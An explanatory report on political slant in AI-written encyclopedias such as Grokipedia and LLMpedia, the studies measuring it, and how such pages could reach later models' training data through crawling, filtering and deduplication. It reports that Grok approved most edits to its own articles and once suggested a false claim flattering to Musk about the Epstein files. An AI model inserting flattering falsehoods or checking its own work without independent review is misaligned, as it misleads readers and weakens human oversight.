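# Politically slanted AI-written encyclopedias as training data for later AI models

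## What slanted synthetic reference text is and why it matters for training

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia whose articles come from a language model, an AI system that produces text by predicting one word after another. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched it in October 2025 and presents it as a less biased alternative to Wikipedia, which volunteers write. Both sites have a biography of Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, and both report that in April 2019 he signed the "Heartbeat Bill", which prohibits abortion once a doctor can detect cardiac activity in the embryo. Wikipedia's sentence includes only those facts. Grokipedia's also opens by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate" and adds that the cutoff typically falls at around six weeks of pregnancy.

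Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, used Political DEBATE, a program that classifies political text, to estimate the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives. The result was 0.000005 for Wikipedia's sentence and 0.9999996 for Grokipedia's. These probabilities measure how certain the classifier is, not how far the text leans, so they make the difference look larger than it is. The shift over DeWine's whole biography is modest. Its score, the average probability that a sentence's author supports conservatives minus the average probability that the author supports liberals, was 0.056 on Wikipedia and 0.182 on Grokipedia. The added phrase is also true, since DeWine has opposed abortion for decades.

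Automated programs copy web pages like this one in bulk, and AI developers train new language models on the copies. The new models then write more pages. Grokipedia opened with about 885,000 articles, and by August 2026 its site map listed 5.9 million pages, according to a Lawfare article that Mike Masnick quotes on the technology site Techdirt. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles using only what the models had absorbed in training.

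Synthetic text is text written by a language model. A reference corpus is a large body of encyclopedic text that people consult as fact, whether people or models wrote it. Grokipedia is both synthetic text and a reference corpus.

### How text gets into a language model

Developers train a language model in stages, the first and by far the largest of which is pretraining. The model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next more probable. This repeats over trillions of tokens. Nobody marks the sentences as true or false, or as politically left or right. Baack (2024) points out in *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* that the data are too massive for people to label or even review.

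A pretrained model can continue any text but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers fix this in post-training by showing the model examples of good answers, or by having people rank several answers to the same question and adjusting the model towards the preferred ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the pretraining stages of the larger version took about 47 days and post-training about nine. Although post-training is shorter, it can shift a model's politics, so a chatbot's political lean may come from the pretraining text, from post-training, or from both.

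Most pretraining text comes from a web crawl, a bulk copy of web pages made by a program that follows links. A small nonprofit, Common Crawl, runs the main public one. Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models released between 2019 and October 2023 and found that at least 64% of them used a filtered version of Common Crawl. New sites can enter quickly. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. But a crawl covers a small part of the web and favours domains that many other sites link to.

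The fraction of a training corpus that earlier models wrote is its synthetic share, α:

α = tokens that models wrote ÷ all tokens in the corpus

Developers sometimes raise α on purpose by having one model rewrite web pages for another to learn from. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), two categories of synthetic web text supply 17.83% and 12.35% of the first training phase, so α is at least 0.30. It may be higher, because these percentages include only text the developers knew to be synthetic. They would count a Grokipedia article from an ordinary crawl as natural web text.

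A generation is one round in which a model is trained, writes text, and has that text enter the next model's training data. The next model may belong to a different company. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) studies the case where different models train on each other's outputs, which is closer to how the public web works. In the experiments in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), models tended towards collapse, a loss of variety and accuracy over generations, when synthetic text replaced the original data, but avoided it when synthetic text accumulated alongside the original data.

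### What counts as slant

Slant here means a text's consistent lean towards one political side, in framing, selection or sourcing, measured against a stated baseline. Leaving out the baseline causes most of the confusion about slant. Koch and Posztos measure Grokipedia against Wikipedia. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) reviews two earlier studies which found that both encyclopedias mostly adopt left-leaning framings, with Grokipedia modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. On those findings, a person could correctly call Grokipedia either left-leaning or right-leaning, depending on the baseline.

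Wikipedia is a convenient baseline for measuring slant, but it isn't neutral. Its editors may cite only published material, and Yasseri (2025) argues in *Grokipedia* that its coverage therefore inherits the biases of the media and universities it draws on. Measuring how far another encyclopedia differs from Wikipedia doesn't show which of the two is fairer.

The classifier that Koch and Posztos used also cannot distinguish taking a political side from describing someone else's. A dry list of a conservative politician's votes may well score as conservative. Comparing two biographies of the same person reduces this problem but does not eliminate it, because one biography may spend more sentences on the person's positions.

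A text can lean through the facts it selects. The six-week detail in Grokipedia's sentence shows how a few words can affect the slant, although it is not obvious which side the detail helps, because opponents of such laws also cite it to show how early the ban begins. PolitiFact found that Grokipedia often removes context from its articles, which is also a form of selection.

Framing is the choice of words and emphasis for facts that both versions include. "Pro-life" is the anti-abortion movement's name for itself, and starting the sentence with it presents the signing as an act of conviction. Sourcing is the choice of whom to cite. The studies that Vlahos and colleagues review found poorer citations in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, and the gap was wider in political and controversial articles. Weak citations amount to slant only if they repeatedly favour one side.

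Slant differs from factual error. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, complains of inaccuracy, but a wrong date or employer usually helps neither party. The DeWine sentence is accurate but slanted, so ordinary fact-checking would miss it. Saeed and Razniewski checked a minority of their machine-written articles, drawing up to ten claims from each and comparing them with independent evidence. For one model, GPT-5-mini, on subjects that Wikipedia covers, Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and did not settle 30.5%. Their instructions for extracting claims excluded opinions, so loaded adjectives were never checked.

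In a separate experiment on political lean, the models wrote about the same topics in three personas: scientific and neutral, left-leaning, and conservative. The topics included the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonization in Southeast Asia and, as a politically neutral control, ancient Babylon. Each combination of topic, persona and model covered about 1,000 subjects, for a total of about 27,000 articles. The design is useful because it changes only the persona while holding the model and topic fixed. The baseline is the neutral persona's text, which carries whatever lean the model already had.

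Censorship by omission is a separate problem, in which a government or company keeps a subject out of an encyclopedia altogether. A classifier then has no wording to score, so the gap can only be found by checking against an independent list of what the encyclopedia should cover. The border between this and slanted selection is blurry. A workable rule is to investigate who removed a missing article and why, but to treat missing facts across many existing articles as slant if they are always awkward for the same party.

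Some differences between articles are random noise. A language model asked to write the same biography twice will produce two wordings, and one may come out slightly to the right of the other by chance. The average of n independent differences of this kind shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, whereas a consistent lean stays the same size. A large sample is therefore much better evidence of slant than a single pair of sentences. Koch and Posztos found Grokipedia to the right of Wikipedia in 89% of 572 Republican biographies, where chance would give about half. The difference between noise and a consistent lean probably matters for training too, since pretraining pools patterns from an enormous number of documents.

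### Why encyclopedias count for more than their size

Grokipedia would make up less than 0.3% of the pages in one of Common Crawl's monthly crawls, even if the crawl took every page on Grokipedia's site map. The argument for worrying about it is based on the kind of text an encyclopedia is and how developers have treated such text.

Encyclopedias cover even minor officials and small towns about which little else is written. Of the subjects that came up in LLMpedia, 43% have no Wikipedia article. There may be little human writing on such a subject, so the wording of a machine-written page could have more influence on what a later model learns, though this inference has yet to be tested.

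They also use one calm, confident voice. Yasseri warns of an "illusion of consensus" in model-written text, where an authoritative answer hides disagreement. Wikipedia uses a similar voice but shows disputes in its edit histories, discussion pages and warnings on contested claims. Much of this is lost when Wikipedia becomes training data. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, describe removing hyperlinks, comments and formatting from Wikipedia to prepare it for Meta's model. The model therefore received the text without the links that human readers can follow to judge the sources.

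Free licences have also helped. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text under a Creative Commons licence that requires attribution and the same terms for adaptations. Triedman and Mantzarlis, in *What did Elon change?* (2025), found that 56% of the Grokipedia articles they collected carried Wikipedia's licence, and these were on average 90% similar to the Wikipedia originals. The rest, which differed more from Wikipedia, fell under xAI's own terms. According to Koch and Posztos, Grokipedia's text is governed by xAI's community licence, which forbids using it to train general-purpose AI models other than permitted modifications of xAI's own. So the articles with the most room for a new slant may also have the most restrictive terms. LLMpedia's terms are looser. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), a companion paper, releases the articles for any use with attribution, with a request that anyone who redistributes them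 clearly mark them as AI-generated. Restrictive licences may offer little protection against crawling. Baack recounts evidence from a lawsuit that Common Crawl held a substantial amount of New York Times content when ChatGPT launched.

The last reason is that developers habitually train on Wikipedia, often repeating it several times in a run. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes English Wikipedia as a component of most language models. If a source holds n tokens and supplies a fraction w of a training run of T tokens, the model passes over that source w × T ÷ n times. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper introducing GPT-3, describes a run of 300 billion tokens. Filtered Common Crawl held 410 billion tokens and made up 60% of the mix, so the model trained on 0.6 × 300 ÷ 410, or 0.44, of it. Wikipedia held only 3 billion tokens but made up 3% of the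 mix, and the model went through it 3.4 times. A Wikipedia article therefore got nearly eight times the exposure of an average crawled page. OpenAI's stated reason was quality, and it accepted "a small amount of overfitting" in return. Three years later, LLaMA's mix was 4.5% Wikipedia, and the model went through it 2.45 times, compared with 1.10 times for its main Common Crawl portion.

These figures are historical, and the extra weight given to Wikipedia seems to have since moved to later stages of training more than it has disappeared. In Olmo 3's main pretraining mix, Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04% of 5.93 trillion tokens, less than one full pass through them. The next stage is a shorter run on 100 billion selected tokens, where 3% of the text consists of questions and answers that another language model wrote from Wikipedia passages. Nvidia follows a related pattern.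 *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a late phase of pretraining that shifts towards high-quality sources, with Wikipedia as the example. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), where Wikipedia is still its own category, the corresponding shift comes about three quarters of the way through pretraining.

All of this special treatment was for Wikipedia by name, so it doesn't automatically extend to Grokipedia. A Grokipedia page would normally enter the training data as one crawled page among billions. It could be given more weight if an automatic filter rated it highly for resembling an encyclopedia, or if a developer added Grokipedia as a separate source.

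### The chain from one encyclopedia to the next model

For a slant to spread from an encyclopedia to later models, several things must happen in order. First, a model writes slanted articles. A crawler copies them, and they pass the developers' filters. A new model then learns the slant from them during pretraining, despite the other text it trains on about the same subjects. The slant appears in the new model's writing, whether in answers to users or in new web pages. Finally, some of that writing enters another model's training data, and the process repeats. A chatbot can also repeat a slanted page without having trained on it, by retrieving the page while answering.

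Public warnings tend to treat the path from encyclopedia article to model output as a single step. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia, predicts "a spiral of distorted knowledge" in *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) if models train on faulty Wikipedia articles. The prediction concerns errors rather than slant, and it assumes that every step succeeds. Whether each step does is a separate empirical question, and any of them can fail. Olmo 3's web pages, for example, can't include Grokipedia because they stop at the end of December 2024, ten months before it opened. Another model might absorb the slant but never display it if post-training pushed its answers the other way. The measurements of DeWine's biography concern only the writing, so they would hold even if no crawler had ever copied the page.

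## How an AI-written encyclopedia acquires a slant

An AI-written encyclopedia can pick up a slant from the model that writes it, the operator's instructions, the web pages the model reads as it writes, and later edits. Grokipedia is the best-measured example. Outsiders can measure the slant of its articles, but they have to infer the cause because xAI has published neither the instructions it gave the model nor its method.

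### Grokipedia's first year

At its launch on 27 October 2025, Grokipedia had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia. xAI mostly chose subjects that people already looked up. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis downloaded 883,858 of the articles within three days and found that the matching Wikipedia pages drew about 69% of English Wikipedia's human traffic that month. xAI copied from Wikipedia in at least 56% of the articles, the share that carried a Wikipedia licence notice. The article on the Mejia Thermal Power Station in West Bengal had no notice, but it opened with Wikipedia's own sentences, including the grammatical error "Commissioned on 1996".

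The notices may not have lasted long. On 21 November 2025 xAI moved Grokipedia to version 0.2, with a newer model and changes to how it looks up sources. Batzdorfer and Tölkes (2026), in *Directional Semantic Drift Across Grokipedia Versions*, compared 1,387 articles on American and German cities before and after the update. The number carrying the notice fell from 174 to zero. Those 174 articles also ended up further from Wikipedia in meaning than the other city articles, which suggests that the model rewrote them from scratch. The 56% figure from Grokipedia's launch is therefore probably out of date.

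Grokipedia kept changing as it grew to over six million articles, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026) in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*. They date a mass rewrite to 14 March 2026 and a halt in all editing to late April. Measurements of one version may not hold for the next. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie report that the average length of the articles about politicians in their study fell from about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2.

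### The lean of the writing model

A model that learned about a subject mainly in one side's vocabulary will tend to write about it that way. Vlahos and colleagues cite three studies that found most leading models left of centre. A typical model given no political instructions might therefore write an encyclopedia that leans somewhat left.

The evidence on the political slant of Grok, the xAI model that writes Grokipedia, is mixed. A 2024 study placed it with the left-leaning majority of models, while a 2026 study found it to be the only right-leaning model out of eight. xAI released new versions of Grok in between, so both findings could be correct for the versions tested.

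A model's answers to political questions may not predict how it writes an encyclopedia. Koch and Posztos could not tell whether other models would have written the biographies of politicians they studied the way Grok did. Finding out would require having several models write the same biographies from the same sources and instructions.

### The instructions

Instructions can give a model a slant without retraining. The clearest evidence is the persona experiment in *LLMpedia*. Saeed and Razniewski included the persona in the instructions for every stage of producing the encyclopedia, so it affected the outlines and the choice of further subjects as well as the prose. They then counted loaded words in 24 categories, using 30 subjects for each combination of model, persona and topic.

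On Dutch colonization, the left-leaning persona used words such as "exploitation", "plunder" and "dispossession" 5.6 more times per 1,000 words than the conservative persona did, while the conservative persona used 2.3 more words about development per 1,000. On the US civil rights movement, the left-leaning persona gave more space to grassroots organizers and the conservative persona gave more to established institutions. Of 648 comparisons, 37 passed a test strict enough that chance alone would rarely produce even one. On ancient Babylon, the differences on contested political themes were not significant.

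Accuracy hardly changed between personas, so fact-checking would catch little of the slant. Among claims the evidence could settle, the share that were correct differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas with the same model and topic.

xAI's instructions to Grok are mostly unknown. According to Adair, Musk said that programmers told it to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", which has no political direction. The pattern of rewriting is a better clue. Of 2,056 launch articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93.1% lacked the Wikipedia notice, compared with 44% of all articles. Triedman and Mantzarlis suspect that xAI gave Grok different instructions for controversial subjects. In one of their examples, Wikipedia's passage on media bias in the United States traced its history from the partisan newspapers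 of the 18th century, while Grokipedia defined it as an "empirically observed left-liberal slant" in major outlets. They had only a few such examples and treat them as a reason for further study.

In *How Similar Are Grokipedia and Wikipedia?*, Yasseri and Mohammadi (2025) found that Grokipedia's rightward shift was concentrated in certain contested subjects, so they also suspect a deliberate decision by its creators. This is plausible but far from proven, because a model following the same instructions for every article could produce the same pattern. People on every side write a great deal about contested subjects, which would give the model more material for rewriting those articles.

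### The pages the model retrieves

Grok appears to retrieve web pages as it writes. If those pages lean one way, a summary of them will tend to lean the same way, even if the model and its instructions are neutral. Saeed and Razniewski compared articles on 1,000 heavily edited subjects with Wikipedia's versions, scoring the overlap in distinctive vocabulary from 0 to 1. Grokipedia's articles averaged 0.493, and articles that their own system wrote from memory averaged 0.256. They take this as a sign that Grok's input included Wikipedia's text.

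Grokipedia cites about twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but they are worse on average. Triedman and Mantzarlis judged their quality using a list on which Wikipedia's editors rate 880 websites.

| Wikipedia editors' rating | Share of Wikipedia's citations | Share of Grokipedia's citations |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Blacklisted | 0.04% | 0.1% |

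Sites on Wikipedia's blacklist are a tiny share of citations, but 5.5% of Grokipedia's articles cited at least one, compared with 0.6% of Wikipedia's. Grokipedia cited the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, and Wikipedia cited neither. Using Wikipedia's own list favours Wikipedia, and Triedman works part-time for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to the foundation behind Wikipedia. However, separate ratings based on expert assessments of news sites gave a similar result. Neither the blacklist nor the ratings cover most of the citations. Grokipedia's sources look more scholarly by one measure, with 19 academic sites among its 100 most-cited, compared with two among Wikipedia's.

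Some of Grokipedia's sources are Grok's own earlier answers. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to publicly shared conversations between Grok and users of X, Musk's social network. The article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one of these conversations for a sentence about a food contamination scandal. The conversation began with a user asking Grok to "dig up some dirt" on Verhofstadt, and this hostile request determined what Grok looked for.

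*Selective divergence between Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the political leaning of the news outlets that the two encyclopedias cite. Of the 20,000 most-edited Wikipedia articles, 17,790 were found on Grokipedia. Each article's score was the average political leaning of the news outlets it cites, based on the outlets' social media audiences. About 34% of the pairs were close in wording and style, and their sources barely differed in leaning. In the other 66%, Grokipedia's sources were further to the right on average, although many individual articles moved left. Even in this group, the news outlets that Grokipedia cited most were mostly left-leaning.

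News sources shifted furthest right in articles on religion, history, and literature and art. Politics was among the subjects where the articles differed most overall, but not among those with the largest rightward shift in sources. The longer preprint of the same study lists languages and business in place of literature and art, so only the findings for religion and history seem reliable.

Wide retrieval also explains much of what critics admit Grokipedia does well. Adair counted 32 errors in its biography of him, but he credits it with finding details in remote parts of the web, adding context that Wikipedia often lacks, and balancing articles that need it. He complains that Wikipedia's biography of him has no criticism of his work. A wider search can correct a slanted omission, though it can also introduce one. DiResta and Robertson describe many Grokipedia articles as thorough and well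 structured. Grokipedia had a readable summary of the Canadian actress Ellen David's career and a table, while Wikipedia described her career in one long sentence of film titles.

### Edits after publication

Readers cannot edit Grokipedia articles directly. They highlight a passage and suggest a change through a form, and Grok approves or rejects it. In the first months, the median decision took about three minutes. Grok also suggests changes to its own articles. DiResta and Robertson collected 225,496 suggested edits from 34,519 pages and found that two automated accounts, "grok" and "Grok Editor", had made 57.8% of them, so in most cases Grok wrote the article, suggested the change and decided whether to accept it.

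Wikipedia's safeguard against slant is disagreement among its editors. Koch and Posztos cite earlier work finding that Wikipedia articles with more revisions show less bias. A model reviewing its own suggestions is unlikely to provide the same check, since any lean it has would affect both the suggestions and the review.

Most of the suggestions were probably harmless. About 97% were labeled as factual updates, and Grokipedia approved or implemented 76.5% of those before the halt. But some users tried to push articles in a political direction. Thirteen people made 42.6% of all human suggestions, so a small group could have had a large influence.

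Columbia Journalism Review reports that Grok's own suggestions also seem to draw on trending topics and daily news on X. On 31 January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's article that the Epstein files had never mentioned him, although a batch released the day before mentioned him several times. This is a single suggestion, but it shows that a false claim favorable to Musk can reach the editing queue.

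The rewrite of 14 March made this history hard to reconstruct. Each suggestion was tied to a passage, and when the passages changed, many accepted edits began to appear in the log as rejected. The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved edits from launch week, and nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include their content. The log would mislead anyone who used it to find out when a slant entered an article.

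Editing then stopped in stages as the automated accounts became inactive between March and mid-April. DiResta and Robertson found no decisions on suggestions after late April. They compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including some asking Grokipedia to mention SpaceX's stock market launch in June. For five months, readers had no way to get a slanted sentence corrected. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reported that Grok began rechecking some articles and processing suggestions again in late September.

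However, edits do not seem to be the main source of the slant. Koch and Posztos measured the same Republican politicians' biographies in February and November 2026, before and after the March rewrite. The average rightward shift from Wikipedia was 0.126 the first time and 0.125 the second. If the slant had built up through small edits, it would probably have changed when Grok rewrote the text. It barely changed, which suggests that it comes from the model, the instructions or the retrieved pages, though the rewrite may have been only partial.

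### How far the finished articles lean

The smallest of the studies, *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (Eibl, Coppolillo and colleagues, 2026), covered the most contested subjects. It compared Grokipedia's and Wikipedia's articles on abortion, cannabis legalization, climate change, gender identity, gun control and immigration. A classifier trained on about 360,000 newspaper articles scored each sentence from 0 (left) to 1 (right). Most articles on both sites averaged left of the midpoint. Grokipedia was to the right of Wikipedia on all six topics, and the difference was statistically clear on four. Its articles on gun control and cannabis averaged about 0.6, right of the midpoint. On four of the topics, Grokipedia's scores also tended to cluster near both ends of the scale more than Wikipedia's did. Because the study covered only 12 articles, it is weak evidence about the rest of either site.

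Vlahos and colleagues studied articles from late March 2026, after the rewrite, about 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world. Four language models (Claude, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral) rated each article from −2, strongly biased against the politician, to +2, strongly biased in favour. The researchers tested how the ratings varied with nine features of the politician's party that human experts had scored, such as its position on economics or on LGBT equality. The models judged 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's to be biased one way or the other.

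The favourability rating of Grokipedia's articles rose by 0.221 points for each standard deviation a party was further to the right on economics, while Wikipedia's showed no significant change. Support for LGBT equality was associated with less favourable articles on Grokipedia (−0.095) and more favourable ones on Wikipedia (+0.077). All four models, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia. The gap was smallest for Grok, whose ratings were on average 0.424 points from neutral for Grokipedia and 0.383 for Wikipedia. Grok's ratings are weak evidence that its own lean is not the whole cause of the slant, since a model that shared the articles' slant might be expected to rate them as neutral.

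The most precise measurement is also the one that most complicates the idea of a right-wing encyclopedia. Koch and Posztos compared 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians' biographies in November 2026. For the 1,022 who had served in Congress, they had a score of how liberal or conservative each politician's votes were, running from roughly −1 to +1. A biography's lean, as measured by their classifier, rose with this score on both sites. The slope was 0.210 on Wikipedia and 0.437 on Grokipedia, about twice as steep. Subtracting one line from the other gives the average shift between the two sites:

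shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × the politician's voting score

On Grokipedia, a politician at +0.5 moves 0.18 to the right, while one at −0.5 moves about 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero at about −0.30, so moderate Democrats move slightly right and the most liberal ones move left. This is why Democrats as a group barely moved in the February data (0.001). Grokipedia spreads politicians further apart and also adds an overall shift somewhat to the right, so conservatives move further than equally committed liberals.

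The pattern does not look like favouritism towards Musk's allies. The 27 Republicans in races where his political action committee spent at least $100,000 shifted by 0.172, and 31 in comparable races without its money shifted by 0.156, a difference that could be due to chance. Koch and Posztos suggest that Grok may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Vlahos and colleagues review a study of 395 article introductions that is consistent with this. It found that Grokipedia's articles on US politics were more laudatory than Wikipedia's and put less emphasis on controversy.

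### Where the findings agree and conflict

Across the studies, Grokipedia is on average to the right of Wikipedia where the two differ politically, and the difference is concentrated in part of the site. In the 98,013 biographies of notable people that Koch and Posztos matched, most of them not US politicians, the average shift was only 0.002. Much of Grokipedia still leans left on the absolute scales used in the studies of contested topics and of news sources. The two-peaked distribution of scores in Eibl and colleagues' articles is consistent with the wider political spread in the biographies.

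The findings conflict over liberal politicians. Judged by the voting scores, the biographies of the most liberal members of Congress sound more liberal on Grokipedia. But Vlahos and colleagues found that Grokipedia treats socially liberal politicians less favourably. Triedman and Mantzarlis also noticed that its introduction to Pramila Jayapal, a left-wing Democratic congresswoman, mentioned the backlash after she called Israel a "racist state".

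Part of the conflict comes from measuring different things in different samples. An article can describe a politician's views in her supporters' words and still give prominence to attacks on her. Koch and Posztos's February figures are consistent with this. In Democrats' biographies, the average probability that a sentence's author supports liberals rose by 0.043, and the probability that the author supports conservatives rose by 0.044. In Republicans' biographies, only the conservative figure rose appreciably, by 0.129. Democrats' biographies therefore gained wording from both sides on average, but the figures don't show whether individual biographies gained both kinds, or whether moderates' biographies gained one and liberals' the other.

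The classifiers cannot settle this, because they can mark a neutral sentence as slanted. Eibl and colleagues' classifier marked one Grokipedia sentence as left-leaning, though the sentence only reports that the Sandy Hook school shooting killed 20 children and six adults and renewed calls for federal action. The classifier learned to associate such sentences with left-leaning newspapers because those newspapers write about such events more often, or in similar words.

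The same problem affects the doubled slope. Wikipedia's slope of 0.210 suggests that plain descriptions of a politician's positions already move the score, so if Grokipedia devoted twice as large a share of its sentences to them, its slope could double without any loaded words. Koch and Posztos found a similar ratio among pairs of about equal length, but that does not rule this out, because articles of equal length can still devote different shares of their text to a politician's positions. People would have to read and label individual sentences to separate framing from emphasis.

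Language models are not obviously better judges. Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek 86.9%, and all four models gave the same rating in 24% of cases. Vlahos and colleagues defined neutrality in terms close to Wikipedia's policy, which might have favoured Wikipedia. When they removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. They did not check the ratings against human readers.

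### State-aligned encyclopedias

An operator's politics can fall outside American party lines. Ruwiki, a state-sanctioned Russian encyclopedia, copied Russian Wikipedia and altered articles to conform to Russian law. People edit it, so it shows what an operator's rules can do without the influence of a model's lean. It is also easier to study than Grokipedia because it runs on the same software as Wikipedia, which lets researchers follow individual edits and editors. Triedman and Mantzarlis could not do this for Grokipedia.

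BaiduWiki, from the Chinese search company Baidu, uses AI to translate encyclopedia articles into other languages. The source article mostly determines what the translation covers, so if Chinese censorship has kept an event out of the source, a faithful translation will omit it too. The translating model could also add a slant through its choice of words.

A left–right classifier would be poor at detecting either kind of slant, since support for a government's account of a war or a protest has no fixed place on that scale. The scale would also be a poor way to describe the slant of the models themselves. Vlahos and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, falls with the left-leaning majority on economic and social questions and differs from it mainly on geopolitics.

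## How web pages become training text

A slanted article can affect a later model's pretraining only if the training corpus includes a copy of it. A crawler must first copy the page from the website, and the copy must then pass several automatic filters. Grokipedia's biography of Mike DeWine is a useful example to follow through these steps because it is fluent, well organized and somewhat to the right of Wikipedia's version.

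Few developers carry out all of these steps themselves. Baack found that most used a version of Common Crawl that someone else had already filtered, such as Google's C4 or Pile-CC from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research lab. One group's choice of filters can therefore affect many companies' models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts Common Crawl at over 300 billion pages and probably more than 100 trillion tokens.

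### Permission to crawl

A website can post a file called robots.txt that tells crawlers which pages they may visit. Compliance is voluntary, but Common Crawl respects these files. According to PPC Land's *xAI launches Grokipedia with 885,279 articles as Wikipedia alternative* (2025), Grokipedia's file at launch barred eight crawlers from the whole site, including those of Common Crawl, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. It let search engines index the site but included the signal "ai-train=no", and it cited a European copyright directive to reserve xAI's rights. PPC Land interprets this as a way to keep the text from competitors while xAI can still use it. But markers in the file showed that Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, managed these rules, so xAI may simply have switched on a standard setting.

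If xAI kept the rules, DeWine's biography should not be in Common Crawl. There is no direct public evidence that any Grokipedia page is in Common Crawl or any named training corpus, but this is only weak evidence that none is, since few people may have looked. Common Crawl publishes an index of the addresses in each crawl, so it is easy to check whether Grokipedia pages are included. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides ready-made data on the domains in 96 crawls and the addresses in three filtered corpora, but it came out in June 2025, before Grokipedia opened.

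The biography could also reach a developer without Common Crawl. For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis copied the site and released the copy on Hugging Face, where developers share datasets and models. Grokipedia's robots.txt does not apply to that copy, but the licences still do, so a developer who wanted to respect them would have to separate the articles under xAI's terms from those under Wikipedia's licence. People can also paste passages into other websites that allow crawlers.

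Sites that block AI crawlers also affect the rest of the corpus. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The figure for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Common Crawl's crawler was barred by 40–50% of reputable sites and fewer than 5% of misinformation sites.

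Blocking could raise the share of misinformation in a crawl. Suppose misinformation sites supplied 5% of a crawl's news text before any blocking, and reputable sites the rest. If 45% of the reputable text and 5% of the misinformation then disappeared, the misinformation share would rise to 4.75 ÷ (4.75 + 52.25), or 8.3%. The real change is probably smaller in most corpora, because developers also use crawls from before the blocks. This change is also in reliability, not political slant. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues counted both centre-left and centre-right outlets as reputable and did not test whether the text that remains open leans left or right.

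Blocks on Common Crawl extend well beyond news sites. TechnologyChecker, which sells data on the software websites use, reports figures from a September 2026 Cloudflare sample of 4,242 robots.txt files. In that sample, 430 rules barred Common Crawl's crawler and 165 allowed it.

### Selecting pages and extracting their text

Even if xAI lifted the block, Common Crawl would take only part of the site. It never copies a whole domain, not even Wikipedia. It decides how many pages to take from a domain partly by the domain's harmonic centrality, which measures how easily links from the rest of the web lead to it:

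H(x) = Σ 1 ÷ d(y, x)

The sum covers every other domain y, and d(y, x) is the fewest links needed to get from y to x. A domain that links directly to Grokipedia adds 1 to Grokipedia's score, and a domain two links away adds 1/2. A link in an article attacking Grokipedia counts as much as one in an article recommending it, so the controversy over its slant could increase the number of its pages in a crawl.

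The crawler saves each page as code. Common Crawl's June 2026 crawl holds 354.59 tebibytes for 2.10 billion pages, or about 186 kilobytes per page, while the text of a 6,500-word article takes up only about 40 kilobytes. An extraction program strips out menus, headers and footers and keeps the main text. DeWine's biography would come through almost intact because it consists of long paragraphs under clear headings. On articles adapted from Wikipedia, Grokipedia puts the notice crediting Wikipedia at the bottom of the page. The program could easily discard this notice as a footer, and the corpus would lose a record of where the text came from.

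Language and rule filters come next. Most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl keep only English. Typical rules delete lines that don't end in punctuation, or whole pages that contain a word from a banned list. Developers designed these rules to catch menus, spam and pornography. The phrase "a longstanding pro-life advocate" is ordinary English in a complete sentence, so it doesn't trigger them. Machine-written text can also pass. Baack cites research that found thousands of machine-translated Japanese patents in C4.

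These rules can create slant even though they cannot detect it. The banned-word list used for C4 also tends to remove harmless writing from LGBTQ communities, because it includes words that those communities use in ordinary ways. A larger share of the training text about these communities would then come from people outside them.

### Removing duplicates

Developers delete repeated text so that a model doesn't waste training on it. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, a common method breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words and measures how many of them two documents share:

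J = sequences found in both documents ÷ sequences found in either

If two articles each contain 1,000 different five-word sequences and share 900 of them, their Jaccard similarity (J) is 900 ÷ 1,100, or about 0.82. A deduplication program with a cutoff of 0.8 would delete one of the articles. Rewriting lowers J quickly, because changing one word alters up to five sequences.

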